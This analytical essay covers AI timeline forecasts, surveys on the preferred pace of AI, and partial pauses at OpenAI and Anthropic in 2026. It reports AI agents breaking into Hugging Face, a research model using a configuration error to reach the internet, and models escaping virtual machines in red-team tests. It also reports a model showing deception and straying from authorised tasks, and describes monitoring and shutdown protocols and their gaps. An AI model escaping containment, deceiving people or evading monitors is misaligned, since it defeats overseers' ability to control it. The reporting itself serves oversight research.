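Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027* and 2028 when the group published it. By late 2025 it was as late as 2030, and in August 2026 it was about 2028 again. In November 2025, the group added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, not their median. A year later, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil of Mechanize. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20%. Patel adds that the two agreed on more than he had expected, including the need for a plan that makes sense.

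Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Even under Plan A, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, his estimates imply about a 15% chance (18% × 85%) that governments adopt the plan and it avoids such a catastrophe. He told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right plan, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

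The new forecasts may make the plan's schedule too slow. In the story, the president acts in about 2029, and the monitoring equipment takes a year or two to get ready. But the group now expects AI to overtake human AI researchers in 2027. If so, a president who acted in 2029 would be too late. Kokotajlo had already told Lawfare that he regretted having almost nothing important happen in the story before the agreement with China. He now thinks that regulating American companies first would make an agreement more likely. By 1 December, the group's shorter timeline had led Lifland to recommend an American pause as soon as possible, years earlier than in the story, with negotiations towards the same goal to follow.

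### Christiano's forecast and his advice

Paul Christiano's prediction and recommendation of November 2026 are easy to confuse because he gave both in the same interview. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thinks it is significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. These estimates are consistent if the 50% assumes that superintelligence already exists and covers any length of time afterwards. As a rough check, which is not Christiano's own calculation, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year multiplied by a 50% chance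 of losing control of it gives about 17%. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to METR's findings and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

He recommends that companies stop improving their algorithms for pretraining and reinforcement learning until their security is better, which might take six to twelve months. He worries that poor security could make it impossible to slow down later. If a company stopped work on a dangerous system, a rival could steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work.

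The argument for this advice is mostly about theft, though Christiano's forecast makes the advice more urgent. Someone who expects superintelligence in ten years could accept it, since a method that a rival can steal is a problem on a longer timeline too. Even people who share Christiano's forecast could reject the advice if they thought companies could fix their security without stopping research.

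The length of the pause also depends on what would end it. Patel mentions only security in his notes, while Mowshowitz writes in his summary that alignment must also be ready. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, so waiting for alignment could take far longer than a year.

### Jurkovic's case for an early pause

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) bases his case for slowing down more directly on his timeline. He expects AI to dramatically speed up AI research during 2027 and superintelligence to arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows down. He thinks the leading company might solve alignment during that speedup. If it doesn't, he argues, then in a substantial share of cases only a pause or aggressive pacing within the next six to twelve months can prevent catastrophe.

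He concludes from this that most people doing non-technical work on AI safety are pursuing strategies that will take too long. He says they should press the companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby the state of California. He recommends lobbying Washington for a pause only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months.

The argument depends on a fast takeoff as well as a short timeline. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027 but took another decade to become superintelligence, campaigners could wait to see what it was like. The timeline forecast has also moved a lot. Jurkovic originally expected AGI in about 2027. In February 2026, he added a note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that moved his median to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been too bullish. In November, after METR's report, he moved it back to the end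 of 2027 in another note.

If the February forecast was right, there is time to pass a federal law, and a campaign aimed only at the next six months would neglect it. But a campaign for a law that takes three years is useless if the November forecast is right. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

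### What a scenario can and can't show

Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go beyond scenarios and use war games, in which someone is assigned to break the plan. His example is a Japanese navy war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. He says the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. The planners dismissed this result because they believed the Americans did not know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

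Writing *AI 2040* exposed similar weak points, including that slowing AI research would not by itself end the race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. *AI 2040* therefore includes limits on growth, which someone thinking only about AI models might have left out.

Another risk is the overhang of computing power if the agreement collapses. Kevin Frazier, Lawfare's host, raised this with Kokotajlo. He called the data centres built during the slowdown "dry tinder", a phrase he credited to Tom Davidson. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a danger. His group guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. A takeoff that would have taken a year would then take about five weeks.

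The paper's answer is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States and China would each have access to kill switches. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. If war came, each country could easily seize the other's data centres, so the owners would wreck them first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres. Destroying the data centres would remove the extra compute, but not the better training methods that companies had published in the meantime. It would also crash an economy that by then depended on AI, so a government might hesitate until it was too late.

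Another weakness of publishing methods, a LessWrong commenter argued, is that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which inspectors would never find. An author replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to stricter rules if there was enough political support.

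A scenario like *AI 2027* can show whether a sequence of events is coherent, and where it isn't, but not how likely it is. Readers tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. *AI 2027* acknowledges that it depicts one of many possible futures. It argues that concrete predictions are still worthwhile because others can dispute them and later check who was right, and it announced plans for thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

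Their record is some reason to take their forecasts seriously. In a scenario written in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Jurkovic also cites an estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research by as much as *AI 2027* predicted for about March 2027. This is evidence about the pace of progress, but only weak evidence about its outcome.

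The two scenarios also can't settle which path is better, because the government in *AI 2040* makes only good decisions, while the one in *AI 2027* behaves as the authors expect. A fair comparison would need a third story, in which people move quickly and also choose well. Both stories also assume that alignment is hard. If it is easy, racing might end well too, and a decade's delay would achieve much less. Readers can accept every event in *AI 2040* and still disagree about whether they would want to live in a country where 8% of people have jobs. Kokotajlo expects life there to be materially wonderful and socially "bewildering and scary".

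Publishing a story about a race may also encourage one. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the group is inadvertently reinforcing a harmful narrative about competition with China. He would rather deny that it is a race, since the winner would lose control of its AI. Kokotajlo answers that policymakers in Washington already think in terms of a race and that the group wants to show them a way out, but he grants that Ngo may be right. In their debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. That position is hard to reconcile with the group's fallback, Plan B, which can extend to sabotage.

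Finally, a plan built for fast progress could do harm if progress turns out to be slow, because it would delay useful products and medicines to prevent a danger that was not close. Alexander understates this harm when he writes that if the world is merely on track for some impressive AI products in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". A ceiling on capabilities would do little harm if progress is too slow to reach it, but inspections, limits on algorithmic research and compulsory publication, which could discourage companies from investing, would do some harm at any speed. Governments that are unsure how fast AI will advance therefore have a reason to prefer limits that take effect only when it reaches a dangerous level, provided they can recognise that level in time.

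## What researchers, company employees and the public say they want

Kokotajlo, Christiano and Jurkovic all expect fast progress and want it slower, but they are only three people, and all of them have spent years thinking about AI risk. AI researchers, company employees and the American public have also given their views on the speed of AI. Their answers are easy to overinterpret, because "slower" can mean quite different things from one question to another.

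### What AI researchers wanted in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Respondents were asked which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

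| Preferred rate | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Altogether, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower. Most respondents chose the current speed or something close to it, but about three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower".

Telling respondents to assume that all projects would change speed equally was a good idea because it removed the worry about rivals. A researcher who opposed slowing down only because China would catch up could still choose "somewhat slower". The answers therefore reflect views on speed itself more closely than most polls do. They don't show which policies respondents would support, since no government can slow every project by the same amount.

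"Current speed" is harder to interpret. Most respondents said that progress in their own area had sped up during their time in it. Someone who chose "current speed" wanted slower progress than they expected if they thought it would keep accelerating, but faster progress than they expected if they thought it would level off.

The researchers also saw serious risks. About 68% thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but 58% gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. About 70% thought society should give more priority to safety research, while only 35% wanted slower progress, so at least about 35% wanted more safety research without wanting slower AI.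 Those two views are consistent if one thinks safety research can speed up enough to keep pace.

### Did the researchers who expected speed want it?

Taken together, respondents to the same survey gave a 10% chance that by 2027 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues report these forecasts separately from the preferred speeds, so readers cannot tell from the published totals whether the people who expected fast progress were the ones who wanted it. For example, if 50 out of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years and 38 want faster progress, anywhere from none to all of those 38 could be among the 50.

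The most relevant evidence is a comparison by region, but it is mixed. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others did. They gave higher median probabilities both to extinction (10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe) and to an extremely good outcome (15%, compared with 10% for those who had studied in North America). The higher risk might make them want slower progress, while the higher chance of a very good outcome might make them want faster progress.

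The forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked when all tasks would be automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2047. When they asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, which is nearly the same event, it was 2116. The date for all tasks also varied, from about 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, to 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. A researcher could therefore seem to expect fast or slow progress partly because of the version of the question they received.

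The preferences may also be out of date. In 2023, respondents collectively thought AI would take about 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. This doesn't quite meet the survey's definition of the task, which allowed no human help, but progress has been faster than most respondents expected. Some respondents who wanted "somewhat faster" progress have probably got it, and their answers don't show whether they would now want more.

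### A panel that asks for forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has repeatedly questioned a panel of AI experts since 2025. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found wide disagreement among the experts. Nearly all their forecasts implied much slower progress than the heads of AI companies had warned of. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened about a year after the forecast.

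The experts also estimated the likelihood of three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society, and in the rapid one, it can do years of research in days or weeks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, leaving about half for moderate progress.

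The institute got these figures by asking experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. An expert might answer 23% for "rapid" because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, or because they see a 23% chance that everybody will. Only in the second case is the answer the probability of rapid progress. A reader who raised problems with the summary says the institute agreed to correct part of it.

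*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes questions put to a panel of experts, successful forecasters and members of the public about when AGI and rapid progress would arrive, what might block them, and how AI would affect society. None of these questions is about which speed the panel would prefer. The question about AI's overall effect comes closest, but an expert can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it would do better if it came later. The answers are therefore evidence of what the panel expects, and anyone who cites them as support for speeding up or slowing down must add their own judgement.

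### What 1,386 employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories, now 1,386, ask the US government to support international work on the technical tools and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They write that companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

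The signatories ask for tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) accurately describes the request in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and a signatory could believe that slowing down will never be necessary. The statement contains no limit on AI's abilities, no date and no test for deciding when to use the tools.

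Some signatories apparently think deliberate pacing may not be needed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces comments copied from the site on the first day. In one, Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, calls pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be needed, but says nobody can safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but thinks AI's role in research could make it so within a couple of years. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that trying to slow AI could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.

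Others already want a slowdown. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is "quite afraid" of every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett of Anthropic writes that there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", a claim that overlooks the patients in Bostrom's models. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

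The signatories also disagree about how to do it. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China, which he says has shown interest in cooperating on safety. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants companies to slow down by moving more of their effort into safety, without doing less research and development overall. Her proposal resembles the policy Gan modelled that leaves capability research alone.

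People with much stronger views can sign a statement this mild. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed it in July and resigned in September. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers speak more cautiously to the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed, publicly agreed with him. The number of signatures therefore shows how many people support having the option of a slowdown, but it is a poor guide to how many want a slowdown.

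The statement is also weak evidence of what employees in general want. The signatories chose to sign, and their number doesn't show how many colleagues read the statement and declined. Anthropic employed 533 of the first 1,134 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, so almost half came from Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned about safety. The signatories include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. Amodei and other company leaders signed too, which probably made signing safer and may have put some pressure on their staff. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously.

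### Wanting to hold a model back

By November, some employees were asking for more than tools. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which were hard or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, but others doubt it and say companies should stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

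The sources are unnamed, and alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. But the companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Employees who want to stop training are asking for slower progress, but those who only oppose releasing models may not be. Employees have discussed keeping future models inside the companies, where the models could still help with AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal might even speed up progress, because a company that served fewer customers could use the spare compute to build better models. The AI Futures Project's proposed pause would do the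 opposite by reserving compute for customers.

### What Americans say about the pace

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast when pollsters ask them directly about its speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In that survey, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the share who said the pace was about right as 27%. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

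The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too fast seems stable. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from February 2026, 63% said too quickly, 19% said about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were unsure. The "too fast" share was almost the same as in AP-NORC's results, but fewer people called the pace about right or wanted it faster. Many people who call the pace "about right" may have no firm opinion, though the polls were seven months apart and used different samples.

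Part of the gap between the 64% and the 35% of researchers who wanted slower progress may be real, but the figures don't establish that the public is much more cautious than the experts, because the surveys were three years apart and asked about different things. AP-NORC asked whether AI in one country was developing too fast, and people could agree without having a particular alternative in mind. The researchers had to choose which worldwide pace over the next five years would be best for humanity's future.

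People can also say AI is moving too fast for reasons largely unrelated to superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Good retraining or income support might satisfy him without any delay to AI. Someone who thinks AI is developing faster than the law might be content with faster legislation. Others might want years of delay, but pollsters would record the same answer from all of them. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, about a September 2026 poll, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

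### How the question changes the answer

Many polls ask people to choose between speed and something else, and the results depend on the alternative. When Gallup asked US adults about speed and safety rules, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. The other 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

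A Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). About 80% still preferred a careful approach, but about 20% chose speed, twice the share in Gallup's survey. A careful approach doesn't have to be slow, however. When Fox asked about speed more directly in a January survey, only 59% said AI was moving too quickly, while 33% said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

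Comparing separate polls can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the people and dates differ too. An older poll by America's New Majority Project is a better test because the same people answered the same question twice. At first, 19% preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% did, though half still preferred limits on AI development. Some respondents may have guessed which way the pollster expected them to move.

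More recent polls about the trade-off with China disagree. A Politico poll that Goddard (2026) quotes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* found Americans split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. But in an April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. "Stricter rules" may sound like less of a sacrifice than "slow down", though stricter rules can lead to a slowdown. The China argument divides people more when a poll sets it directly against slowing down. AP-NORC's poll instead asked how important each goal was, without making people choose. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the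 same about competing with China.

The Politico poll also shows that people who see a risk from AI do not necessarily want to slow it down. In the poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. If half of all respondents opposed slowing down when it meant falling behind, at least 13% must have held both views (63% + 50% − 100%). A person could consistently hold both if they thought the danger was remote, or expected a rival to build the same AI with less care.

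None of these trade-offs includes the benefits that supporters of speed care about most. Gallup offered respondents faster AI in exchange for giving up safety rules, and Fox offered it as a way to beat China, but neither mentioned curing diseases sooner. Support for speed might be much higher in a poll that offered a cure for cancer five years sooner, and lower in one that described a 10% chance of extinction.

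### Whose judgement counts for what

The researchers' near-even split is also uncertain because of who took part. Grace and colleagues reached about 18,500 people, and 15% replied, despite an offer of $50 each. The invitations described the survey vaguely to avoid attracting only people with strong views, and checks found no large bias, so the broad pattern is fairly believable. But supporters of faster progress outnumbered supporters of slower progress by less than four percentage points, and a small difference in views between people who replied and people who didn't could reverse that order.

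Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers would not settle what speed is best. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how the question was asked. Researchers may be less easily swayed, but their technical expertise does not cover how quickly a legislature can act or how people will cope without jobs.

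AI researchers are better placed than most people to estimate how quickly safety research can reduce the risk from AI, but their expertise gives them no special authority on values. The best speed also depends on how much risk people should accept for a longer life and on whether future generations count. A nurse or a truck driver can answer those questions as well as a computer scientist, and researchers whose careers depend on AI have a personal stake in the answer. Employees who have seen unreleased models have better evidence of the danger than outsiders do, but many have a financial stake too.

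The public may be wrong about what a slowdown would achieve. Someone who wants AI slowed down for safety might change their mind about a pause if it led to an overhang and a faster takeoff. But people know better than any expert which risks they are willing to take, and this matters a great deal if Häggström is right that such a gamble needs most of humanity's consent. The polls are far from measuring that consent, because pollsters asked about speed, rules and rivals rather than the gamble itself, and surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people it would affect.

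## What companies did when they slowed down

People who want AI to slow down mostly hope that developers would use the time to make it safer. Gan's model needed an assumption about how well developers would succeed. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work and described what they did with the time, so there is now some direct evidence.

| What the company held back | Reason | Length | Position in early December |
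|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed, without internet access |
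| The release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Shelved in September | A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No incident | At least six weeks from November | Still delayed |
| Anthropic's use of new frontier models to improve later ones | No incident | 14 days per model | Newly adopted |

All of these were partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that, even with the measures the two companies had taken by August, "neither is stopping".

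### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI had already used a small pause to improve its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of staff, who saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used those failures to write new tests.

The August pause was larger. It followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. The pause also followed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.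 The company confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra would also wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research going first.

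Most of the changes were to containment and monitoring. OpenAI redesigned its research systems so that a single failure should not let a model reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

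OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17% less for the activity. If the company's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would need about seven weeks of growth to make up the difference. Monitoring could therefore delay that work more than the two-week pause did.

These measures limit what a misaligned model can do but don't make it better aligned. OpenAI also listed changes to alignment training, including rewards that better discourage unsafe behaviour, but reported no results. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real aims. Pachocki told Fortune that OpenAI had designed its training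 to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions this way.

### September as a test of August

The new safeguards were soon tested on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's timings, given in 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed.

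The monitoring easily met its 30-minute target, but the model still got out, and staff took far longer to stop it than planned in the August procedure. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days while it investigated, and added two independent layers of internet barriers.

During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called that standard aspirational because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

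On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company had set its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. This was useful because staff learned about the weaknesses from a deliberate test rather than another incident. The findings also suggest that the defences still had serious gaps after the August overhaul.

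By November, OpenAI could stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The figure isn't directly comparable with September's two and a half hours, which was measured from an alert. But according to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system now also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, so a slow human decision should matter less.

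OpenAI evidently used some of the time to improve containment. It is harder to say how much of this required a pause, because no otherwise identical company had the same breach and kept training. Engineers could probably have built most of the new defences while training continued, but the models would have been working behind barriers that OpenAI knew were faulty. Pauses of two weeks and 11 days are also too short to show much about how a company would use a year. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own reports on the July break-in, but the September timings come from OpenAI.

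The gains also apply mainly to training. OpenAI acknowledges in its November document that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it keeps its models in sealed environments. Before releasing a model, however, OpenAI lets staff use it outside those environments, where it may have access to the internet, their messages and the company's source code. At that stage, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, along with filters and monitoring.

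### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI also gave up a planned release during the September pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

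In this case a developer acted on a bad test result, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that companies in a race will do so. OpenAI now also tests a model's alignment before letting staff use it outside the research systems, so a bad result can hold back internal use as well as sales.

The delay was brief, though. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), within about two months of the decision to shelve its predecessor. OpenAI was evidently satisfied with the model, but its release doesn't show whether the developers had removed the tendency to deceive or only the forms of deception that the tests could detect.

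### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In August, according to Axios, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary. On 30 November, it announced that it would delay pretraining its next model from November to January while staff improved security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

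Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help with capability research. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). This head start is a small way to help safety research advance relative to capabilities.

Anthropic's transfers of staff may matter more than the delay to pretraining, which would gain only two or three days by Lifland's estimate. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior capability researchers. Most of the benefit would have to come from what these people achieve, and it is too early to know how much that will be. Someone who has spent years making models more capable may also need months to become productive in alignment research.

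According to Parekh, Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching. The total suggests that AI can greatly speed up this kind of work, but it doesn't show how many serious weaknesses remain. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.

Anthropic describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But other news may have moved the price, and investors may have thought that such a short delay would cost little.

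Critics question whether Anthropic will be able to do much more on its own. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes that the company intends to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, in which case a pause saved for the crucial moment would be shorter than the delay Anthropic has just announced. Häggström objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days only if competitors do too. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

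### Why METR thought the risk was low

An outside review suggests why Anthropic might need the time. The company had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined that claim in its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

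That is reassuring about July's models but not about their successors. If a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, every improvement reduces the margin of safety, and Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A company using those methods could therefore lose its margin of safety without noticing.

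The review is also useful because METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be cautious about other accounts companies give of their own safeguards, including OpenAI's account of its pauses.

### How far alignment training carries over

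If AI systems' limited abilities provide a shrinking safety margin, alignment research has to replace it. What researchers learn during a delay is most valuable if it also applies to situations and models they haven't yet tested. Gan treats this as an assumption, but some experiments provide evidence about it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that some alignment training carries over surprisingly well to new situations. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

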